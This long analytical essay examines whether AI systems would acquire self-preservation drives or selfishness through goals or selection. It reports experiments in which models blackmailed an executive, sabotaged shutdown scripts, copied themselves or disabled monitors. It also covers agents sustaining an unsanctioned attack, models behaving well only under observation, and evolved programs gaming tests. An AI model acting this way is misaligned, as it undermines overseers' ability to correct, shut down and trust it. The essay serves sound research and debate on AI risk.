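An agent has little use for survival or stored resources unless it has a goal that extends into the future. Boudry thinks current AI systems don't have such goals. He quotes Eric Drexler, a researcher known for his early work on nanotechnology, who points out that developers increasingly combine many specialised models. A single system might start dozens of them for brief tasks, "coordinating with no persistent, unified entity". A model that runs for 40 seconds to translate an invoice has little use for survival beyond that task.

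Boudry also describes a dispute about Plan A, an optimistic scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Séb Krier of Google objected that the scenario assumes AI must be a unified entity with its own drives. The group answered that its scenario includes many AIs with many different goals. Boudry thinks this misses the point, because Krier was asking whether even one AI system would have goals coherent enough for us to treat it as a single agent.

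Boudry's objection that an AI does nothing without a request is a good one against the idea that today's chatbots have private ambitions between conversations. It is less damaging to instrumental convergence, which requires only a task and enough time for obstacles to arise. People give AI agents tasks all day long, so the objection offers little reassurance about them. Heylighen likewise argues that language models have no inner motivation to preserve themselves or compete for resources, but the coffee robot has no such motivation either, and it still has a reason to avoid being switched off.

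A reader of Boudry's blog replied that AI systems already pursue goals for about an hour at a time, and that this length was doubling roughly every seven months. The one-hour figure is now out of date. In May 2026, METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours" and said its tasks were too short to measure reliably beyond that. METR's figure is the time a skilled human would need for tasks that the AI completes successfully half the time. It doesn't show how long the AI works or whether it keeps any aim afterwards. Still, an AI doing a job that would take a person two working days could run out of money, lose access or be shut down before it finishes.

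A goal can also outlast whoever pursues it. A hospital can treat patients for a century, although no nurse works longer than a day at a time, because each shift hands its notes to the next. The models in one of Drexler's compound systems could likewise keep pursuing a goal if they passed along their instructions and results. Whether such a system would protect itself is less clear, since its parts might be as easy to replace as the nurses on a shift.

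### Tests of self-preservation

Since 2024, researchers have tested whether language models resist shutdown. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) reviews the main experiments. In June 2025, Anthropic published a study of 16 models from several companies, including its own. Each model had an ordinary business task and access to the emails of a fictional company. In one version, the model learned from the emails that an executive planned to shut it down later that day, and that he was having an affair. Several models, including Claude Opus 4, tried to blackmail him. When the researchers removed the less harmful options, most models did something harmful, such as blackmail or corporate spying. Telling the models not to do these things made the behavior less common but didn't eliminate it.

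Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI behaviour, ran a simpler test in May 2025. Models worked through a series of maths problems, and a message warned them that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. OpenAI's o3 interfered with the script in 79 of 100 runs when it had no instruction to allow the shutdown, and in seven of 100 when it did. In the same conditions, Claude and Gemini models complied almost every time.

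o3 may have resisted shutdown because its instructions to solve the problems and to accept shutdown conflicted, and it followed the first. In October, Palisade therefore stated more clearly that accepting shutdown took priority over everything else. Most models then resisted less, but few stopped entirely, and xAI's Grok 4 still interfered with shutdown about 90% of the time. In December, Palisade also found some resistance in a robot.

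Apollo Research's earlier tests of OpenAI's o1, published in December 2024, produced much lower rates. When researchers gave o1 a strongly worded goal and led it to expect replacement, it tried to copy itself in about 2% of tests. It tried to disable the system monitoring it in about 5% of tests, and in less than 1% without the strong wording.

All of these experiments put models in situations meant to bring out bad behaviour, so the rates don't measure how often it would happen in ordinary use. Apollo described its work as a test of whether o1 *could* scheme, not how inclined it was to scheme. Anthropic said it had not seen comparable blackmail outside its tests. But artificial conditions can also make a model look safer than it is. Claude attempted blackmail much more often when it treated the scenario as real in its written reasoning than when it treated it as a test.

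The experiments don't quite establish Chin's conclusion that the models were pursuing their goals and had no survival instinct. Palisade found that models resisted shutdown more when they learned that they would never run again. That should make no difference to a model that cared only about finishing its maths problems. The models may have been imitating the way people write about death, or responding to a more dramatic prompt. Palisade also suggests that training could be a cause, because developers often reward models for correct final answers in maths and coding, which may teach them to get round obstacles. A model trained this way might interfere with a shutdown script without thinking about its own future.

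Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, distinguishes behaviour that follows from having an end at all, just as a saw has to be hard in order to cut wood, from similar behaviour that arises by accident from a particular mixture of training, instructions and surroundings. The large differences in how much models resisted suggest that such accidents matter a good deal. If resistance followed from having a task, Claude and Gemini should have resisted about as much as o3 did, unless something in their training held them back.

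Anthropic has since shown that training can greatly reduce one form of the behaviour. According to Chin, training Claude on safety principles and on stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate in one test from 65% to 19% in Anthropic's May 2026 study *Teaching Claude Why*. Chin adds that more recent Claude models score at or near zero on the original test. Anthropic's researchers also found other misconduct, including secret tampering with code and helping a user to commit fraud. Chin attributes this to the same underlying motive, but that seems doubtful for the fraud, which doesn't obviously protect the AI or any goal of its own.

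### The Hugging Face incident

The 2026 attack on Hugging Face targeted a real company, and nobody had designed it to bring out self-preservation. That makes it better evidence than the experiments in some ways, although no experimenter controlled the conditions.

A second reader of Boudry's blog saw "functional self-preservation" in the attack. By this reader's account, the agents kept it going over a weekend with no human help, partly by working from many short-lived computing environments. Their persistence doesn't clearly show a wish to survive, because if each environment was going to last only briefly, the agents were preserving the operation rather than any particular copy of themselves.

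This conduct fits an instrumental explanation. Access and information are useful for almost any goal, and the agents may have wanted them only to do well in their test. Hugging Face would then have mattered to them much as the anthill matters to the builders of Hawking's dam. But their persistence could also be a habit from training that rewarded results, as Palisade suggests for the shutdown tests, rather than a calculation about what would be useful. The agents' conduct alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

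If the reader's description is accurate, short-lived parts can keep up an attack that nobody asked for, so having no lasting entity in charge, as in the systems Drexler discusses, is not much protection.

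## Whether competition among AI systems would select for selfishness

Omohundro's chess robot protects itself because it works out that it can't win games once somebody turns it off. Competition could produce the same behavior in systems that don't reason this way. If companies keep the AI systems that are hard to turn off, and developers model new systems on those, later systems will tend to be hard to turn off too. This could happen even if no system wanted to survive and nobody intended the result.

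Pinker, LeCun and Zador are reassured that AI did not evolve by natural selection. Dan Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, thinks natural selection is about to start acting on AI. He argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish, even if many developers try to build kind ones.

### Hendrycks's argument

His argument has five steps:

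1. AI systems differ from one another, new ones resemble older ones, and some spread more than others.
2. Any population like this undergoes natural selection.
3. Competition between companies and between armies will weaken human control over which systems spread, so natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development.
4. Natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour.
5. So the most influential AI systems will tend to be selfish.

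Hendrycks starts from three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out for natural selection: variation, retention and differences in fitness. He expects AI systems to vary because armies, companies and private users want different things from them. Retention requires only that each generation resembles the last, which happens whenever developers modify an earlier model or reuse its training data. A system's fitness is how widely it spreads. Web browsers meet all three conditions without having genes. Microsoft tied some websites to Internet Explorer and stopped users from removing it, but the browser failed on more and more pages. Microsoft dropped it in 2022 in favour of Edge, which uses the same underlying technology as its rival Chrome.

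These conditions are easy to meet. Cookery books probably meet them, and Hendrycks's main critics accept that AI development does too. The serious disagreement is about the third and fourth steps.

Hendrycks supports the third with a story he labels as fictional. Companies give AI agents goals, such as planning a marketing campaign, and limits, such as not breaking the law. A less scrupulous company tells its agent only not to get *caught* breaking the law. That agent has all the options its rivals have and a few more, so it tends to earn more, and other companies copy it or lose business. Managers whose agents have gone months without a mistake stop checking the agents' work and give them access to bank accounts, and later the power to hire and fire. Each company is afraid of falling behind, and nobody in the story decides to hand control to machines.

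Hendrycks also argues from the history of AI. Programmers could read the rules that Deep Blue followed, but they couldn't do this with AlphaZero, which taught itself. Language models later picked up abilities that their developers had neither planned nor wanted, such as explaining how to build a bomb. At each stage, developers gave up some understanding in return for better performance. This is fair evidence that competition can make AI harder to understand, but it isn't evidence of growing selfishness, since AlphaZero is much more opaque than Deep Blue yet does no more to avoid being shut down.

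The fourth step comes from biology. Male lions often kill cubs that other males have fathered, because the mother will then mate again sooner. By one estimate, this accounts for a quarter of cub deaths. A gene that made lions care for all cubs would soon disappear, since its carriers would leave fewer cubs of their own.

Hendrycks doesn't claim that any of this is certain. He says that unprecedented global coordination could prevent the competition that natural selection depends on.

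### Selfish behaviour without selfish motives

Hendrycks uses "selfish" to mean behaviour that helps a system's own traits to spread, often at the expense of others. The lancet liver fluke is selfish in this sense, although it doesn't know what it is doing. It makes an infected ant climb to the top of a blade of grass, where a grazing animal eats the ant and becomes the fluke's next host.

Software could be selfish in the same way. Hendrycks compares an AI that is easy to deactivate with one that is tightly integrated into an organisation's daily work. Suppose 100 offices use each kind, and every month 10% of the remaining users drop the first and 2% drop the second. After a year, about 28 offices will still use the first and 78 the second, which will make up about 74% of the systems in use. If developers base their next product on the most widely used system, they will pass on the trait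 that made it hard to remove. This could happen even if neither AI had a goal that involved its own survival and both were equally good at the work.

Selfishness in this sense is much weaker than having Darwinian values. Hendrycks writes that when an AI automates a task and leaves somebody jobless, this is often selfish behaviour without any intent. A later restatement of the argument, *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), also counts AIs as selfish if they help people develop more intelligent AI that happens to be harder to interpret, because this reduces human control. A combine harvester would also count as selfish by these standards, because it replaces farm workers. The broad definition makes it easier to show that selection will favour selfishness, but the conclusion is less alarming, since AI systems might all be selfish in this sense without any of them resisting being shut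 down.

Hendrycks does describe a way for such behaviour to turn into a final goal. Some AI systems might become able to edit their own values. Those that came to value their own spread above everything would outcompete those that also cared about things like beauty or friendship, until no other values were left. He calls this "fitness convergence". Bostrom's argument about keeping one's goals implies that an AI that cared about beauty would have a reason not to make this change. But if even a few systems made it, by accident or otherwise, their descendants would start taking over. The more demanding assumption is that such systems would go on competing for many generations without anyone stopping them.

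Hendrycks thinks the usual reasons animals evolve to cooperate wouldn't lead AI systems to help people. Returning favours is worthwhile only while both sides have something to offer, and people rarely cooperate with ravens, for example. Kinship, which favours help between relatives under Hamilton's rule, would if anything make AI systems favour other AI systems that share their code or design. He points out that we are far more closely related to cows than to AI, and we wouldn't want AI to treat us as we treat cows. Competition between groups wouldn't favour helping humans either, because an all-AI group would do better than a mixed one unless the humans contributed something.

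Kinship gives an AI no reason to favour people, but it wouldn't necessarily unite AI systems against us. An AI's exact copy would be a closer relative than a rival company's model, so the AI would tend to favour the copy, much as a lion favours his own cubs over other lions' cubs. Two competing families of AI might be as hostile to each other as to humans, unless they found it useful to cooperate.

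### Blind selection and dog breeding

Boudry and the philosopher Simon Friederich wrote *The Selfish Machine* largely as a reply to Hendrycks. They accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions. But dog breeding also meets them, and they think Hendrycks's conclusions hold only for blind selection, in which nobody chooses the winners. Hendrycks sets aside the difference between natural and artificial selection in an appendix because he considers it of little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich agree about the biology but say the difference is crucial for predicting whether AI will be selfish.

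They use the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's idea of a "Darwinian space". He places a process on several scales instead of classing it as either Darwinian or not. These include how faithfully parents pass on their traits, whether small changes in design bring small changes in success, and how far success depends on an individual's own features rather than luck. Most animal populations are clear cases. Empires are marginal, because they can grow at their rivals' expense but don't clearly have offspring. Most computer viruses are also marginal, because they multiply without mutating.

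Boudry and Friederich think AI development is some way from the clear cases of natural selection. Engineers often redesign a system all at once instead of making many small changes. Companies also borrow ideas from each other, so an AI can inherit traits from several unrelated lines. Most importantly, people with some foresight produce the variants and choose among them. Their choices matter more than where the variants come from, because a breeder who always picks the gentlest puppy will get gentle dogs even if the differences between puppies arise at random.

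The borrowing is less reassuring than the other differences, because it can make evolution faster as well as harder to trace. Bacteria also take genes from distant lineages, and Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* points out that they can acquire antibiotic resistance this way without waiting for the right mutation. An AI might similarly find and adopt code that helps it spread.

Boudry and Friederich use dogs as their model of guided selection. People have bred many kinds for meekness and obedience, and have killed or refused to breed from dogs that attacked humans. The dogs varied, inherited their temperament and reproduced unequally, as Lewontin requires, but the result was the opposite of selfishness. Boudry and Friederich argue that AI is in much the same position. GPT-5 exists because people at OpenAI decided to build it, not because GPT-4 competed in the wild. Developers have a reason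 to change or abandon a system that shows signs of deceit or a hunger for power.

"Domesticated" here means only that humans control reproduction. House cats are at best partly domesticated, because most of them choose their own mates. A domesticated animal can still be dangerous. Breeders have selected some dogs for viciousness, and the American Bully XL sometimes attacks its owner. Similarly, an army could breed AI systems to be as lethal as possible while keeping full control over which ones it copied.

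Boudry and Friederich accept Hendrycks's conclusion for AI systems that "go feral" by copying themselves without supervision and competing for computing time and money. They repeat a story by the computer scientist Pedro Domingos about Robotic Park, a walled jungle in which millions of robots fight for control of the factory that builds their successors. Boudry and Friederich would expect the robots, after many generations, to strive for dominance and resist being turned off.

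They doubt, however, that a superintelligence free of human control would evolve blindly, because it could design its own successors. This is plausible for a single AI without rivals. If there were many, each could plan its own successor, but competition would still decide which successors won, as it decides which companies survive despite their directors' planning.

### Whether a market can act as a breeder

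A dog's owner decides whether it breeds, but an AI product's success depends on the choices of many companies and customers, none of whom may want the overall result. Boudry and Friederich respond with examples of dangerous technologies that became safer under competition. Flying has become much safer over decades of competition between airlines, because passengers want to arrive alive and regulators insist on high standards. After the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 revealed serious security failures at Pan Am, the legal settlements helped bankrupt the airline. Nuclear power now causes very few deaths for the energy it produces, although critics once predicted that competition to build cheap reactors would erode safety.

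These examples show that competition need not make a technology more dangerous, but they are less relevant to products that harm people other than the buyer. An airline that crashes a plane kills its own customers, and other customers notice. Hendrycks's law-breaking agent makes money for its owner at somebody else's expense, so the owner has no commercial reason to get rid of it unless the law provides one. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that a general-purpose AI would be harder to regulate than a reactor, because nuclear inspectors look for known failures such as a loss of coolant, whereas the AI could go wrong in ways nobody has listed. But they see no reason why any of the tests and rules people apply to AI would favour an instinct for selfishness.

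A test might favour selfishness by accident if a selfish system could pass it. Hendrycks gives the example of Volkswagen, which installed software that reduced its cars' emissions during official tests and let them rise on the road. Regulators rewarded the cars for passing, believing they were clean. He also cites the anthropologist Christopher Boehm on why aggression has survived thousands of generations of punishment. Many aggressive people restrain themselves when they might be caught, so they pass their tendencies to their children. An AI that behaved well only when observed could survive in the same way.

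Boudry and Friederich object that an AI must be selfish before it can hide its selfishness, so deception can't explain where the selfishness came from. This seems only partly right, because in evolution a new trait can first appear by chance, and concealment would explain how it lasted and spread. But they are right that one deceptive model isn't enough for a Darwinian explanation, which needs many generations, each slightly more selfish than the last, without developers noticing in time. As long as humans approve each new generation, there won't be very many. Hendrycks's faster timetable, with generations lasting minutes, assumes that AI systems have begun to build their own successors.

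### The 2026 exchange

In April 2026, the evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels took up the dispute in the journal *PNAS*. *Evolvable AI* distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the standard of success and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. Boudry and Friederich draw almost the same distinction, but Müller and colleagues are much less confident that humans will stay in control.

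Their main reason is that people select AI and livestock for different kinds of traits. Farmers select for traits like the taste of milk, which don't affect their ability to control a cow. Developers select for cognitive ability, and humans control other species largely because humans have more of it. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a statement from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, concludes that selecting for intelligence will make AI systems more able, and more likely, to deceive people and escape.

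Boudry replies in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that programmers have selected chess computers for ability for decades, and that the programs are no harder to control even though they now far outplay any grandmaster. The comparison is of limited use, because skill at chess doesn't help a program get out of a computer, but skill at writing software might. Boudry's underlying point is that he thinks more ability gives a system no wish to escape. Müller and colleagues mainly worry that more ability will leave people unable to stop a system that does try, and both views could be right.

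They also disagree about what happens when control is spread among many people. Anyone can copy and modify an "open-weights" model, whose developer has published the trained numbers that make it work. Müller and colleagues think this resembles ecology more than farming. Even if the original company selects for docility, social media platforms may select for whatever holds people's attention, and criminals for skill at attacking computers. Boudry replies that thousands of medieval farmers and dog owners bred their crops and animals without a central plan, and that this variety of aims makes it less likely that every line will end up selfish. He compares breeding an AI to be addictive to what tobacco companies did with cigarettes.

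That comparison helps explain whose purposes such an AI would serve, but it isn't reassuring, because cigarettes have killed so many people. An AI could also spread for reasons none of its breeders intended, as the office system did because it was hard to remove. Darwin placed "unconscious selection" between deliberate breeding and natural selection.

The two sides disagree about an existing system, too. The Darwin Gödel Machine uses a language model to rewrite small programs that do coding tasks, then tests the new versions to find out which are worth keeping. Müller and colleagues describe it as edging towards an ecosystem. Boudry points out that humans set the coding tests, so humans still decide what counts as success. They do, although the machine makes the new versions. *Real-World Robot Evolution*, a paper on robots that reproduce, treats control of selection and control of reproduction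 as separate questions, which gives four possibilities where the breeder and ecosystem scenarios give only two. Applied to the examples so far, they look roughly like this:

| | People choose what succeeds | Nobody chooses what succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| **People control the copying** | Dogs bred for meekness | Office AI that spreads because it is hard to remove |
| **Copying runs without people** | Darwin Gödel Machine | Feral AI |

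Boudry's argument is most persuasive for the left-hand column. Everyone in the debate fears the bottom-right cell, but Hendrycks's argument depends heavily on the top-right one, where people make every copy but don't intend the trait that is spreading.

Boudry had made his case to general readers in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), and *PNAS* published a short version in July. He agreed that uncontrolled evolution would be a serious threat but said Müller and colleagues had overstated how close it was. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answered that even breeding under human control can go wrong. People will have to judge complex AI systems by their outward behaviour, or "phenotype", as a farmer judges an animal without seeing its genes, and tests of behaviour can easily miss a rare but catastrophic failure.

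Testing can easily miss rare failures. Suppose an AI fails disastrously once in every million tasks, at random. If developers test it on 100,000 tasks, there is about a 90% chance that they will see no failures. If customers then give it ten million tasks a day, it will fail about ten times a day.

Boudry responded on his blog that breeders worked this way for thousands of years, choosing dogs by their looks and behaviour without knowing any genetics. That is true, but breeding sometimes went wrong. *The Selfish Machine* itself mentions potato varieties that turned poisonous, which could happen when a dormant gene became active again. A farmer can dig up a bad potato crop, but a rare failure in an AI that can copy itself might leave people unable to control it.

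Deception is another point of disagreement. Müller and colleagues argue that it gives AI systems leverage over people, which the systems might use to gain the ability to replicate. Boudry has said both that a language model's spread doesn't depend on whether it deceives anyone and that AI companies retrain models that appear deceptive. These claims don't fit together well, because if companies change the models they catch and keep the ones they don't, a model's future depends partly on whether its deception succeeds. Boudry also cites evidence that newer models score better on alignment tests, and calls this "domestication working as advertised". It may well be, but a model that behaved well only during tests would also score well.

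The reply also cites reports that AI systems have copied themselves without authorisation. Müller and colleagues think such copying could allow uncontrolled evolution, but do not yet see it as a result of that evolution. They argue that when the possible harm includes the collapse of society, governments should act on the worst outcome experts consider possible. Boudry objects that this ignores the benefits lost by giving up a useful technology. Several countries suspended AstraZeneca's COVID vaccine because of blood clots, for example, although COVID caused far more clots than the vaccine did. He accepts that catastrophic and irreversible risks may be an exception.

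### Who controls copying, and for how long

Despite their disagreement, the two sides recommend similar policies. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents into the wild. The statement from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research calls for "absolute and complete" central human control over AI reproduction. They all think blind competition among self-copying AI systems would be dangerous. Their factual disagreement is about who controls the copying of AI systems and how long that control will last. Hendrycks thinks competition is already weakening human control, Müller and colleagues think people could lose it soon, and Boudry thinks AI is still fully domesticated.

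The control would have to be nearly perfect because partial control selects for systems that can evade it. Suppose a million copies of a feral AI are running, and 100 of them happen to be good at hiding. A clean-up that deletes all the others removes 99.99% of the copies, but every survivor is good at hiding and can pass that ability on. Bacteria evolve resistance to antibiotics for the same reason.

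Boudry accepts this, and thinks that some AI systems will probably go feral, through an accident or somebody's malice. His optimism is mostly about what would happen next. He expects a long arms race like the one against computer viruses, which have circulated for decades without causing a true catastrophe. He adds that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts, and that tame AI systems could help to hunt the feral ones. He admits that humans drove several species of large Ice Age animals to extinction, but says those animals had no clever allies. His argument relies on the tame AI systems staying loyal, which Müller and colleagues doubt.

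One of Boudry's readers suggests another reason for hope. Feral dogs remain different from wolves; they still wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than bite them. An AI that went feral would likewise start with whatever docility humans had bred into it. How long it stayed docile would depend on how fast it reproduced and whether docility put it at a disadvantage.

Feral AI wouldn't have to be superintelligent to do harm. The rabies virus manipulates mammals without any intelligence, as the Hungarian institute points out, and *Robot Evolution* argues that robots with only the intelligence of animals could be dangerous, especially if they cooperated as ants do. But the argument can't predict Darwinian values in a superintelligence that people built and copied under close supervision, because such a system would have no long history of blind competition.

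An AI that breaks out of a test isn't necessarily feral either. A reader of Boudry's blog thinks the Hugging Face attack showed that the boundary between domesticated and feral AI is collapsing. The agents did escape human supervision for a time, but the reader doesn't describe any copies that then made altered copies of themselves.

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose a way to tell when a system is getting close. In their comment on the April paper, they say that regulators should ask not only how capable a model is but also "Can this system become a lineage?" They would assess an AI agent, along with the tools and memory around it, for five properties:

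- It can replicate or start new instances of itself without human help.
- Its instructions, memories, tools or code persist and pass to later versions.
- Something produces variation, for example when the system rewrites its own instructions or merges with another model.
- Some versions do better than others because of rewards, test scores, sales or success at evading control.
- It can act on its surroundings, for instance through a web browser, rented computers or a robot.

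A chatbot that forgets every conversation and runs only where its developer puts it lacks at least the first of these, although it faces plenty of selection from customers. An agent that saved its own notes, rewrote its instructions and rented servers to run more copies of itself could have all five. Rana and Singh would require developers of high-impact agents to record each system's ancestry. They would also forbid agents to acquire cloud computing or deploy themselves without supervision, and would require tests of whether an agent still accepts shutdown in unfamiliar conditions.

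Rana and Singh call for measurable thresholds, but most of those they list are prohibitions and safeguards, not measurements of how readily a system could evolve. Their rules would also work best for companies that already control their own models. They want every variant of an agent to carry a revocable signature, but that would do little about an open-weights model that someone has downloaded, altered and left running on a private computer.

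## What models and experiments show about selection on AI systems

Hendrycks, Boudry and their critics argue mostly from comparisons with lions, dogs and web browsers. Other researchers have built mathematical models of selection on AI systems, or have run small experiments in which language models compete and the losers drop out. Such work can easily show that a population adapts, meaning only that it comes to fit whatever its surroundings reward. If customers prefer polite chatbots and chatbots become more polite, they have adapted without becoming selfish. To show selfishness, researchers would need evidence that systems spread because they take something from other systems or from people.

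### The Price equation

In the early 1970s George Price, a chemist who had taught himself population genetics, published an equation that splits any change in a population's average into two parts:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w × Δz)/w̄

Here z measures how much of some trait a system has, and z̄ is the population's average. A system's fitness, w, is the number of copies it leaves in the next generation, and w̄ is the average fitness. Δz is the difference in z between a system and the average of its copies, and E means the average over all systems.

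The first part, the covariance Cov(w, z), represents selection. It is positive if systems with more of the trait tend to leave more copies, and negative if they tend to leave fewer. The second part, transmission, covers any change in the trait between a system and its copies. It would be negative if developers retrained every new version to show less of the trait.

Suppose 10% of AI systems grab more computing time than their work needs. Each of these leaves 1.2 copies on average, and every other system leaves one. The value of z is 1 for the grabbers and 0 for the rest. Average fitness is then 1.02, and the covariance is 0.12 − 0.102 = 0.018. If the copies are faithful, the transmission part is zero, and the grabbers' share rises by 0.018/1.02, or about 1.8 percentage points. They make up about 12% of the population after one generation, 41% after ten and 81% after twenty.

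People can reverse this by removing grabbers before they spread. Removing one in six each generation cancels the advantage exactly, because 1.2 × 5/6 = 1, and removing more makes the trait decline. If people remove one in five, the grabbers' share falls below 5% after twenty generations. If they remove only one in ten, it still climbs to 34%.

Retraining works through the transmission part instead. Suppose nobody deletes any grabbers, but one in ten of their new copies comes out without the habit. The grabbers' share then rises to 40% and stays there, because in each generation selection lifts it to about 44% and retraining brings it back down. Retraining one in ten stops the takeover that removing one in ten would only delay, because the retrained copies stay in the population and compete with the grabbers.

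Because the equation is only bookkeeping, it holds for cookery books as well as AI systems, and it doesn't show whether grabbing resources helps a system spread. The figure of 1.2 is an assumption, and Hendrycks and Boudry in effect disagree about whether it should be above or below 1. The one-in-six threshold also assumes that people catch all grabbers equally easily, including those that hide their behaviour.

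### AI systems that design their successors

*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) starts from the same equation. If copying changes nothing, a population's average fitness can only rise or stay level, which biologists call Fisher's fundamental theorem. In living things, random mutations usually do harm, so transmission tends to lower fitness while selection raises it. But an AI that designs its own successor might change almost everything in one generation, for better or worse.

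Harris therefore replaces small random mutations with an enormous tree of possible programs. The first AI is at the root, and each branch leads to a program that its parent might design. The programs determine which designs are likely to come next, while humans determine fitness by deciding how much computing power each program's descendants get.

In this model fitness need not rise, because each AI could design a slightly worse successor indefinitely. A program's own fitness is also a poor guide to how its lineage will grow, so Harris defines a lineage exponent, roughly the average factor by which a program's descendants multiply per generation in the long run. Suppose one AI has a fitness of 3 but all its descendants have a fitness of 1, while another AI and all its descendants have a fitness of 2. After ten generations, the first lineage has three members for every AI it started with,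 and the second has 1,024. Their lineage exponents are 1 and 2.

A condition called locking makes the outcome more predictable. It requires every program to have a fixed minimum chance of producing a locked copy of itself. A locked copy produces only further copies of itself, so a good design can't get lost when a successor turns out badly. Harris proves that if locking holds and fitness has an upper limit, nearly the whole population ends up close to the highest fitness it can reach.

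That population's traits depend on what humans reward. Harris considers a case in which a program gains some fitness by being useful and some by deceiving its evaluators. Suppose the most useful design the AIs can reach earns 8 points, and the best way of fooling evaluators adds 2. If the two qualities vary independently, a system can earn both rewards, so the population approaches 10 points, which requires becoming as useful and as deceptive as possible.

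This follows only if deception increases fitness. If evaluators caught liars often enough, honesty would add the most fitness, and by the same theorem selection would favour honest systems. Harris suggests that developers could use automated tests instead of human judgement to decide which systems reproduce. Systems might still find ways to score well without doing the job properly, but they would no longer gain by fooling people. Even then, average scores could be high while one catastrophic program did enough harm to outweigh the benefits of all the others.

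Harris's model leaves out all interactions between AI systems. They can't rob, help or threaten each other, so the model can't show whether self-designing AIs would become rivals. Humans in the model control every allocation of computing power and may still end up with AIs that lie, so Boudry's reassurance about human breeders depends on how well those breeders can judge what they breed.

### Programs that live off each other

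Programs that do interact have been evolving in computers for decades. In about 1990 the ecologist Thomas Ray created Tierra, a simulated computer, and placed a single 80-instruction program in its memory. The program only copied itself, sometimes with errors. When the memory filled up, a routine called the reaper deleted programs, mostly starting with the oldest.

Before long a program with only 45 instructions appeared. It had lost its own copying code and reproduced by running the code of its longer neighbours. Because it was so short, copying it took much less time. These parasites couldn't take over, since they needed hosts, but they became common enough for resistant hosts to spread. Later, some programs evolved that captured a parasite's processing time when it ran their code, and used that time to copy themselves.

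This is a clear case of selection for selfishness in programs far too simple to want anything. Ray did not reward theft, but he let programs run each other's code, and these parasites could not have reproduced otherwise. Because nobody chose which programs would survive and the programs did no work for anyone, Tierra is a fair model of feral AI but a poor model of products that companies sell and customers can reject.

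In another experiment, selection defeated a test. The computer scientist Charles Ofria wanted to stop mutations that made programs copy themselves faster in Avida, a later system of self-copying programs. He tested each mutant in isolation and deleted it if it was faster than its parent. Copying speeds levelled off for a while, then started rising again. The programs had evolved not to copy themselves when given the test's unusual inputs, so they passed. When Ofria made the test inputs look like the normal ones, programs evolved to copy faster only some of the time, which gave them a chance of passing.

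None of these programs had a concept of a test. They did what Volkswagen's software did, but nobody had designed them to. Ofria tried to act as a breeder and controlled which mutants survived his test, but he ended up selecting for the ability to pass it.

Small language models can now take the place of such programs. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, built a tiny model that outputs the text of a program. Running the program trains a new model to output the same text. Hintze followed one lineage for three generations, and 14 or 15 of every 20 offspring were exact copies. The others all had fatal errors, because almost any change breaks the program. Hintze then added comments, which the computer ignores. A spelling mistake in a comment passed to all 20 of the next generation, so harmless errors can be inherited.

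Selection improved replicators of this kind, but it also lowered their mutation rates. Unlike an organism, a language model can lower its mutation rate to zero, and then nothing new can evolve. Nothing new can evolve either if an AI just copies the file containing its trained numbers. Such an AI could spread widely without becoming more selfish, although selection could still favour it over models that already differed from it.

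Hintze's models evolved to be better at copying a text, an adaptation that didn't obviously harm anyone. Hintze also considers reproduction by teaching offspring currently infeasible for large language models, both technically and economically.

### A market that the agents knew nothing about

In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) tested selection on a full-sized language model. Twenty agents, all running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered arithmetic questions such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936). They differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each question. Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and received 100 for every answer, right or wrong.

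In one market, a wrong answer brought a fine of 500 units, so an agent had to be right 80% of the time to break even. The other market had no fines but charged one unit for each token of output. (A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one.) When an agent went bankrupt, another copy of Claude rewrote the prompt of one of the five most profitable survivors, and an agent with the new prompt replaced the bankrupt one. The agents never learned the payment rules, received no feedback and had no memory of earlier rounds, so they could not plan for the market.

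A neutral condition had no payments or bankruptcies. Two agents chosen at random left in each round, and the replacements got rewritten versions of randomly chosen prompts. Each condition had ten runs of 25 rounds, with these average results:

| Condition | Accuracy, first and last round | Tokens per answer, first and last round |
|---|---|---|
| Fine for wrong answers | 37% → 94% | 312 → 443 |
| Charge for tokens | 37% → 10% | 309 → 160 |
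| Neutral | 38% → 67% | 310 → 383 |

Accuracy collapsed in the token market although nothing there penalised a correct answer. Claude gets sums right more often when it writes out the steps, which uses more tokens. Across all 1,751 agents, the correlation between accuracy and token use was 0.82, so selection for lower token use also reduced accuracy. The surviving prompts included lines such as "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory". In eight of the ten runs, the whole final population descended from a single founder. The agents were still using 160 tokens to earn 100 units, so on average they were still losing money, though much more slowly than at the start.

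The neutral condition shows why the transmission part of the Price equation matters. Nothing favoured accurate agents there, yet accuracy rose by 29 percentage points. The rise was not statistically significant over ten runs, but Pilgrim and colleagues can't rule out that Claude tends to make prompts more thorough whenever it rewrites them. Such a tendency may account for some of the improvement in the market with fines.

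Final accuracy was still significantly higher in the market with fines than in the neutral condition, but token use was not. The comparison is rough because the neutral runs replaced two agents per round, while the market with fines replaced 0.74 on average, so the neutral prompts had more chances to drift. The fall in accuracy in the token market is more convincing evidence of selection because it went against whatever tendency the rewriting had.

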